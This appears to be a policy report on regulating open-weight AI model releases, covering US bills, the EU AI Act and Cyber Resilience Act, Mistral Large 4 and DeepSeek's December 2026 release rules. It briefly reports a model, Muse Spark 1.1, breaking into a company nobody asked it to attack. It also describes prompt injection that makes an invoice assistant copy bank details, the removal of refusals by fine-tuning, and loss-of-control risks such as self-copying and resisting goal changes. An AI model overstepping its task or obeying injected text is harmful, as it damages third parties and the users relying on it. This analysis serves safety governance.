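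The MONITOR Act would make the biggest difference because it would require approval before an advanced model's release. If that requirement applied to published weights, a regulator would make the release decision that OpenAI and Thinking Machines made for themselves. The Act would also introduce the licensing that Trump's order avoided. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to notice a dangerous model and use its power to block it in time. Once the weights were published, the regulator could order the developer to remove its own copy and perhaps put pressure on American hosting sites, but such controls have limits.

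The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test a model without its safeguards while the developer was still deciding whether to publish it. It would also make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties. This liability rule seems to fit a case like Muse Spark 1.1, which broke into a company nobody had asked it to attack. It fits less well when a criminal removes a downloaded model's refusals and tells it to attack a hospital, because the user intended the attack. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Open models currently trail closed ones by three to seven months. If that lag holds, open models would by then be well ahead of anything closed laboratories offer today.

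The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access to open-weight models, which it credits with lowering the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Requiring approval need not threaten most of that benefit if the rule covers only the most capable models. Ergo was well behind the frontier when Amazon published it, so such a rule might not have applied to any American open model now available. The rule also wouldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

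## The EU AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has put both policies into binding law, whereas the US framework is voluntary and exempts open models. The AI Act gives open-source models lighter duties unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires most software and hardware sold in the EU to be secure by design. Together, the laws put substantial duties on developers before they publish a powerful model's weights, and on companies that later build products with those weights, but hardly anyone has to keep the published weights themselves secure.

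### What open-source models escape under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, separately from the products that contain them. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the training data summary. The summary partly answers CISA's complaint that buyers can't tell what open models were trained on.

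The exemption requires more than open weights. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: the model must have a free and open-source licence, the provider must not make money from it, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. The law firm BCLP adds that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and that charging for technical support can count as making money from the model.

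A model with systemic risk loses the exemption altogether. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model lacks the relevant capabilities.

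The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models in this class must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure. In practice, they must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Lawmakers wrote in the Act's preamble that early notice is especially valuable when a developer plans to release a model as open source, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release.

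These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to order a recall, started on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal would not change the dates for general-purpose models.

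The definition is hard to apply to open models because it compares a model with the current frontier, which open models have recently trailed by three to seven months. A developer could argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, even if it is more dangerous than any model that existed a year earlier. For now, the compute threshold covers many such models. But the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They had written the code for 5 to 15 developers, and they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. If it does, a level of hacking ability that counts as a systemic risk in 2026 might no longer count as one by 2028.

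### How the Code of Practice treats a planned release

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission (2025) listed Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

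Signatories may publish weights only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin, under criteria they have written down. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes fine-tuning attacks, and must suit the way they plan to distribute the model. This is a demanding standard for open weights because refusals are easy to remove, so a developer that applied it honestly would have to run a worst-case test. The chapter's testing rules support this reading, since they require signatories to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about.

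Developers still choose their own criteria, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. OpenAI kept its thresholds private, but signatories must explain theirs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The chapter also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, including withholding the weights at first.

The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. Until then, the protection must withstand at least a team of about ten experienced attackers with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt even before publication if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little. But the wording doesn't make clear whether the model must be weaker at everything, and a mediocre model with unusual skill in virology could still be worth stealing.

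Any stronger open model triggers that exemption, whether or not anyone has assessed its risks. The Code is stricter about comparisons that excuse a developer from outside testing. The comparison model must have completed the full risk process itself or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, and the developer must know enough about it to compare the two. A signatory therefore can't skip outside tests just because an unassessed Chinese model is already as capable. This partly addresses the problem of small increases in risk adding up, although developers may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk.

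After release, a signatory can monitor the model directly only where it hosts the model itself. For downloaded copies, the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code gives some indirect methods:

- watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of use
- taking incident reports, including anonymous ones, and paying people who find flaws
- collecting information on breaches of the licence and the harm that followed
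- marking outputs so that others can trace them to the model

These methods can reveal a common problem among honest users, or a careless criminal, but are unlikely to reveal someone who runs an altered copy privately. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, but these deadlines run only from when they learn that their model was involved. The monitoring duty also lasts only until the developer stops making the model available. A developer that took down its download page could therefore argue that its monitoring duty had ended, even if thousands of people still had copies.

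The AI Office doesn't approve releases. A signatory sends it a full risk report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if it first sends an interim report with its main reasons for going ahead. If the AI Office then finds a serious mistake in the report on an open model, other people may already have had the weights for three weeks.

### Secure by design as a legal duty

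The CRA covers "products with digital elements", from smart fridges to accounting software. Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer must assess the security risks, remove known exploitable vulnerabilities and choose secure default settings. It must then fix vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Sorena, a compliance software company, notes that automatic security updates should be on by default where applicable, but that this doesn't apply to products mainly meant as components. These duties resemble CISA's 2023 principles, except that a manufacturer can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover.

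The CRA entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its duties start later. According to the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. The design and update duties start on December 11, 2027. The Commission's July 2026 guidance left these dates unchanged.

The manufacturer's duties don't apply to most free open-source software. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the July guidance, a publisher that gives such software away isn't placing it on the market. Donations or optional paid support don't normally change this. But a publisher becomes a manufacturer if it charges for the software, uses the software to make money from other products or services, or requires users' personal data for unrelated purposes.

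The CRA also sets lighter duties for stewards, such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source software that businesses use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. It doesn't have to provide five years of updates and can't be fined. A company that sells one version of a program and gives away another has a steward's duties for the free version.

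### Are weights a product?

It is unclear whether the CRA covers weights published without accompanying software. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) quotes the law's definition of software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles*, a chip maker's guide to the law, takes "computer code" to mean either source code or the instructions that a processor runs directly, and weights are neither of these.

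The narrower reading of the CRA, which excludes model weights on their own, seems stronger, because a definition broad enough to cover a plain file of numbers might also cover any large table of data that a program uses. The case for including weights is that a release usually comes with some code, such as the program that splits text into tokens, and that the CRA covers components that companies sell separately. Some model files also run code when a computer loads them, and the law firm CMS mentions about 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code in this way. But these are reasons to cover the code in a release, not the weights themselves.

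Even if weights are software, the publisher's duties might be light. A publisher could claim the treatment given to open-source software, but it would need a licence that gives users all the usual rights and source code that is openly shared. The source code is hard to identify when a model's training code and data are secret. If the claim failed, or if the free weights helped to sell a paid service, the publisher might have all the duties of a manufacturer, including providing updates for years. The role of open-source steward would suit weights much better, because a publisher can run a security policy and report flaws even though it can't update other people's copies.

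Models published before December 2027 would mostly be exempt from the design duties in any case, because the duties don't apply to a product on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies it. Orrick notes that later downloads of the same version don't count as placing it on the market again. Someone could therefore download a 2026 model in 2030 without its publisher owing any updates.

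The CRA applies to software that customers run themselves and generally excludes services that a provider runs for them. A model available only through an API is therefore usually outside the law, unless a product needs it to work and the product's maker is responsible for it. This means closed models aren't clearly worse off than open-weight models under the CRA.

A product that contains a model is covered much more clearly. CMS says a business that sells its own product under its own name with a model built in is the manufacturer, whether it uses an open model or a commercial API. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together.

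### One model under both laws

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model in January 2028, when the duties in both laws apply. A small software firm builds the model into an assistant that reads invoices and emails, and sells it to businesses that install it on their own computers.

| Situation | The publisher | The software firm | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights | Assess the product, check the model and set safe defaults | Get a regulator's approval |
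| Attackers exploit a flaw in the assistant | Possibly nothing | Report it and protect customers | Repair the published weights |
| Someone fine-tunes the model lightly and gives it away | Keep monitoring the original model | Nothing | Test the altered version |
| A criminal removes the refusals and attacks a hospital | Report the incident if it learns that its model was involved | Nothing | Stop the altered copy from working |

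The law firm Freshfields explains that in a case like this the publisher is the provider of the model and the software firm is the provider of the AI system. Because the model has lost the open-source exemption, the publisher must give the software firm documentation that would be optional for a weaker open model. This documentation makes it easier for the software firm to check what it is using.

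The firm then has to deal with prompt injection, since anyone can send its customers an invoice with hidden instructions. No known method prevents this completely, but the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities presumably doesn't outlaw every product that reads email with a language model. Orrick says that manufacturers may leave some risk if they have addressed it well enough. If they can't address it well enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. The firm could, for example, let the assistant draft emails but require a person to approve each one before it is sent. That protects customers without relying on the model to recognise every hidden instruction.

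Suppose that in 2030 attackers find hidden text that makes the assistant copy bank details into its drafts, which employees approve without reading closely. Once the firm learns of the attack, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must also tell whoever maintains the faulty component, in this case the publisher, and supply a fix free of charge. The publisher may have no obligations, because its AI Act duties concern systemic risks, and the theft of bank details from a few hundred businesses probably isn't one.

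The firm could add a filter, fine-tune the model or replace it, but would have to retest the product each time. It also has to support the product for at least five years, which is a long time in AI. DeepSeek released V4 Pro and moved its API customers to another model within five months. A large software company can probably cope, but a small one may prefer to pay a company that curates open models, or to use a closed model and depend on its provider.

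Fine-tuning affects responsibility differently under the two laws. According to CMS, it is a strong sign of a substantial modification, which makes whoever sells the modified product responsible for it under the CRA. CADE reports that under the AI Act, a company may become the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who removes them and republishes the weights for free would therefore usually have no obligations under either law.

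According to Freshfields, a publisher's duties can also pass to the software firm if the publisher clearly excludes the EU market and the firm uses the weights there anyway, because the firm then becomes the model's provider. It could have to meet the systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't train and may not be able to test properly. This can happen in practice, since Meta's licences for some Llama models have excluded companies based in the EU.

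### Mistral Large 4

The Paris company Mistral had to deal with these rules when releasing Mistral Large 4. On October 6, 2026, it opened a public preview of the model through its API and said it would publish the weights at the end of the month. The model has 1 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Until publication, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

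Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned to publish Large 4 on October 27 under its own custom licence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the weights were on Hugging Face by October 29.

Mistral Large 4 probably counts as a systemic-risk model. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, for roughly two months by Franzen's account. At full speed, that many chips could do about 5 × 10^25 operations in two months, so the training run would have passed the 10^25 threshold at a fifth of full speed, and developers usually do better than that. If the model does count as systemic-risk, it loses any open-source exemption, whatever its custom licence allows.

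The staged release fits the Code well. Outsiders had access to a less restricted model before the weights became public. The model also probably went on the market with the preview, so the AI Office should have received a risk report while publication could still be stopped. Even with the maximum delay, the full report would have been due on October 27, the planned publication date.

The testing period seems short, however. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and October 6 to October 27 is 15 working days. Mistral may have started its own tests earlier, but it kept training the model during those weeks, and the model's score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%. A signatory that deliberately changes a model is supposed to finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed version. Tests of the early October model couldn't by themselves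 establish that the improved one was safe to publish.

When it released the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on three public tests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Like Inkling's safety scores, these figures apply only to the unmodified model.

Mistral also promotes the model for security work that closed models refuse. The preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. This is an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. But attackers also have to reproduce a flaw before they can exploit it and, as with GLM-5.2, they can ask for help without stating a bad purpose.

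The models already available strengthen the case for publication. On an index of finding, reproducing and patching vulnerabilities, Mistral Large 4 scored 51% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 57%. Mistral's release therefore probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. Under the Code, though, a signatory also has to find the risk acceptable by its own criteria, and a comparison with DeepSeek's model isn't enough to establish that.

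Outsiders may not be able to check Mistral's reasoning, because the full risk report goes to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. An open-weight model seems to meet that condition easily, since the people who run and modify it have to manage the risks that its developer no longer can. Mistral's most useful disclosures would be test scores for the less restricted version and the results that would have made it keep the weights private.

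## DeepSeek's December 2026 rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek has written its own rules for releasing models, whereas Mistral published Large 4 under EU rules. On December 3, 2026, the Hangzhou company published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks from its models, including when it will publish weights. DeepSeek treats releasing weights for download as the riskier kind of release and sets stricter conditions for it, while the US framework exempts open-weight models from review. DeepSeek's conditions cover much of the secure-by-design requirements that apply before a release, but they depend heavily on the company's own judgement and loosen as other companies publish stronger models.

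The policy may no longer be in force. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4. The article gives no reason, so DeepSeek may be revising the policy, may have withdrawn it or may have moved the file. Users had already saved copies, and Chinese journalists had described the contents in detail.

### Separate approval for downloads

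DeepSeek starts by restating its commitment to open weights. It credits them with speeding up research, letting outsiders check how models behave, and keeping local users' data under their own control. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company assesses four kinds of risk throughout a model's life:

- **Cyberattacks**, mainly large-scale ones.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, obtain, release or use a weapon.
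- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. This includes a model copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals, and seeking power.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) sets out three questions that evaluators answer about each risk: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release make the risk acceptable.

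刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that could deceive people from one that also tends to. Whether a model has this tendency matters most for loss of control. Its absence is much less reassuring against a deliberate attack, because the attacker supplies the intention and can fine-tune away any reluctance in the model.

DeepSeek approves hosted services and downloads separately because service-side safeguards don't reach downloaded copies. ChinaTechNews notes that a model approved for the hosted service doesn't automatically qualify for download. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek must also run tests without service-side safeguards in all four risk areas. In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without these safeguards.

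These tests may still underestimate what an attacker could do. Published accounts of the policy describe turning off the filters around the model, but none mentions training the refusals out of the model itself, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. DeepSeek could easily do this fine-tuning, because it has the weights, the training code and the staff.

### The three levels

DeepSeek next compares the model with the strongest publicly downloadable model and the world's leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the model gets a separate level for each kind of risk, regardless of its overall ranking.

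| Level | How the model compares in one risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | A routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation and approval from the ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
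| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer mitigations that keep working after release. This is a sensible rule for open weights because it favours measures such as filtering the training data over measures that exist only on DeepSeek's servers. The rule on staged release is weaker, since DeepSeek has to consider it but can decide against it.

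A red-line analysis checks whether a model comes too close to an unacceptable level of danger. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that sets five across the four risk areas. 观察者网 says the framework defines a risk by where the model runs, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. The red lines should therefore be a fixed limit, whereas the levels depend on what other companies have released.

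DeepSeek also estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It records how uncertain the estimate is and why, along with the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't release the model as planned. Its other options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

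Comparing models fairly will be difficult, especially on hacking. Some leading closed models refuse most security work, so they can score near zero on tests of skills they have. Others, such as Claude Mythos 5, are available only to vetted users, so DeepSeek may be unable to test them. Both problems make the best closed models look weaker than they are. DeepSeek would then be more likely to place its own model at L3, so the error would at least make the rules stricter.

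### A model that is weak in biology and strong at hacking

Suppose that in March 2027 DeepSeek finishes a model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as the best closed models. It is behind the best open-weight model in biology knowledge, manipulation, and the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

DeepSeek might first approve the model for its hosted service, where it can block attempts to write cyberattacks and watch for suspicious accounts. That approval wouldn't cover publishing the weights, so DeepSeek would test the model again without the filters. It would then place the model at L1 for biology, manipulation and loss of control, and at L3 for cyberattacks.

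The L3 rating determines the release decision because anyone who downloads the model gets all its abilities, so its weakness in biology doesn't offset its strength in hacking. An average across the four areas, or an overall ranking in which the model came fifth, could have hidden the hacking risk.

The red-line analysis would then have to consider particular attackers, such as a criminal with one rented server who might be able to use the model to break into a poorly maintained hospital network. If DeepSeek concluded that the danger was clearly below the red line, it would record the margin and ask the ethics committee for approval. If the committee approved, DeepSeek could publish the weights, and the model card would have to give the reasons for the decision.

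If the analysis found no adequate margin, DeepSeek would keep the weights private. It could try to remove the dangerous capability, but that would probably make the model worse at programming. DeepSeek could publish a weaker version instead and offer the full model to defenders through its service. If the weaker version was still better at hacking than any open-weight model, it would be at L2 and would also need the committee's approval.

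DeepSeek could also wait until a stronger model was available to download. Its own unchanged model would then drop to L1 for cyberattacks as well, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. In 2026, open-weight models caught up with closed ones after roughly three to seven months. If that continued, another company would probably publish a model with similar hacking skills between June and October 2027.

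### Why the lowest level keeps rising

The upper limit of L1 is already high. DeepSeek can now classify as L1 a model that is slightly worse at hacking than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro is comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic still restricts because of its capabilities.

Lighter requirements make sense for a model that adds little to what attackers can already download. But because the rule measures only marginal risk, small increases can add up. L1 does not require DeepSeek to check whether the strongest open-weight model has itself crossed a red line.

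Recording a model's cumulative contribution could help, if DeepSeek uses the record. Published accounts don't give the starting date for the count or the size of cumulative contribution that would stop a release. DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which in principle covers L1 too. But a routine assessment is less likely than a red-line analysis to find such a risk. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of capability, even if a stronger model is already public.

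Most of DeepSeek's models probably belong in L1 for now. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was weaker than the strongest open-weight models in every area it tested. Under the new policy, DeepSeek could have published that model after a routine assessment. The stricter conditions will affect DeepSeek's releases only if it overtakes Moonshot and its other open-weight rivals in at least one risk area.

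### Secure by design before and after release

DeepSeek's policy meets many secure-by-design duties before release. Staff check where training data comes from, filter it, and then train the model to behave safely. They assess the model at important points in training so they can fix problems before it is finished, when doing so is easier. DeepSeek also promises to protect unreleased weights from theft, which matters a great deal for an L3 model that it has decided not to publish.

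The model card should help companies that build on the weights. According to 程, it will describe the training data, the model's known limitations and the risks that DeepSeek assessed. It will also summarise the test results, including those from outside evaluators, and explain why DeepSeek decided to publish. This is more than most open-weight developers disclose. A hospital could use the card to choose a model and decide what filters to add.

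After release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about its models and take reports of problems through a public contact address. If it finds a fault, it can change its training data or methods and publish a better version. But it can't update, monitor or recall existing copies, so it assesses downloads separately.

DeepSeek also wants its licences and terms of use to cover the four kinds of harm. But ChinaTechNews reports that it publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets people use them for any purpose. To forbid cyberattacks, DeepSeek would have to change the licence or add separate terms. The new restrictions might give it grounds to sue a company that carelessly broke them, but they would hardly deter a ransomware gang.

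### Who checks DeepSeek's judgement

The new AI ethics committee makes the final decision on releasing weights at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee also oversees the policy, considers major changes to it and receives reports of serious incidents.

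This gives senior people responsibility for safety, much as CISA's principles recommend. But several of them have reasons to want a release. Product managers want customers, and the people who built a model usually want others to use it. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder to hide a bad test result. A committee of insiders can still see the result and approve the release anyway. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed, but it doesn't have to.

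The safety margin at L3 raises a similar problem. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, not numerical limits, and must document the margin only in its own records. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must send its full risk report to the AI Office, so a regulator can at least question its reasoning. DeepSeek's policy doesn't provide for outside access to the record. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis, and concludes that organisations in the EU may still need to test the weights themselves.

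Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. DeepSeek could instead show the full analysis to an outside evaluator and publish only the evaluator's conclusion. It has already let Concordia AI publish findings that DeepSeek couldn't veto. But Concordia AI helped write the red lines, so a different organisation would be a better judge of whether DeepSeek has applied them properly.

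Liu doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model that customers want to download and a competitor is about to publish a similar one. Outsiders may never learn how close the decision was if DeepSeek holds the model back. If it publishes, they will have a short explanation in the model card but no way to check the margin.

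### What other Chinese developers are doing

Alibaba and Tencent have announced a different approach. 观察者网 reports that both will make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks to lower the risks of publishing the weights. This would be security by design in a fuller sense because it would change the model itself. But refusals are easy to remove and hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill, so the companies would still have to decide whether to publish, though these plans could make that decision easier.

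Moonshot has no rule like DeepSeek's. When it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would have been at L2 or above for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's policy, and arguably at L3. The policy might still have allowed the release, but only after a red-line analysis and a committee vote. DeepSeek's caution therefore protects the public only while DeepSeek is ahead of its open-weight rivals. Moonshot's releases also determine how strong a model DeepSeek can publish at L1.

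### Openness and control in Chinese policy

The Chinese government could apply the same limits to all of these companies. So far it has encouraged both openness and control without explaining how much of one it would give up for the other. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as full support for open weights, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi went on to call for "security and controllability" and ended with a warning about loss of control.

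The pairing of development and security dates back to at least 2014, when Xi said that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models, so it covers more than publishing weights. Webster concludes that the government recognises the tension but hasn't decided how to resolve it.

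China has good reasons to keep allowing open releases. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Open releases also suit companies short of advanced chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. But Stanford HAI cautioned in December 2025 that there was no guarantee government support would continue.

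Webster argues that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or other means. The releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 therefore suggest that officials found the risks acceptable. That seems likely, although officials may have paid less attention to some releases than Webster assumes.

Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models to escape censorship is unlikely to make the Chinese government restrict them, although people often predict it will. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Developers build some political restrictions into the weights, and although users could train these out, they would still need a way to spread what the model wrote.

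Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible reason for limits. Chinese hospitals and power companies also run old software, and an attacker anywhere can download a Chinese model and use it against them. When Webster wrote in August, the best Chinese models were well behind the leading closed ones at hacking, and the risk evidently hadn't been enough for the government to step in. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed that gap, and Moonshot was still able to publish it. Officials might change their minds if someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on a Chinese hospital.
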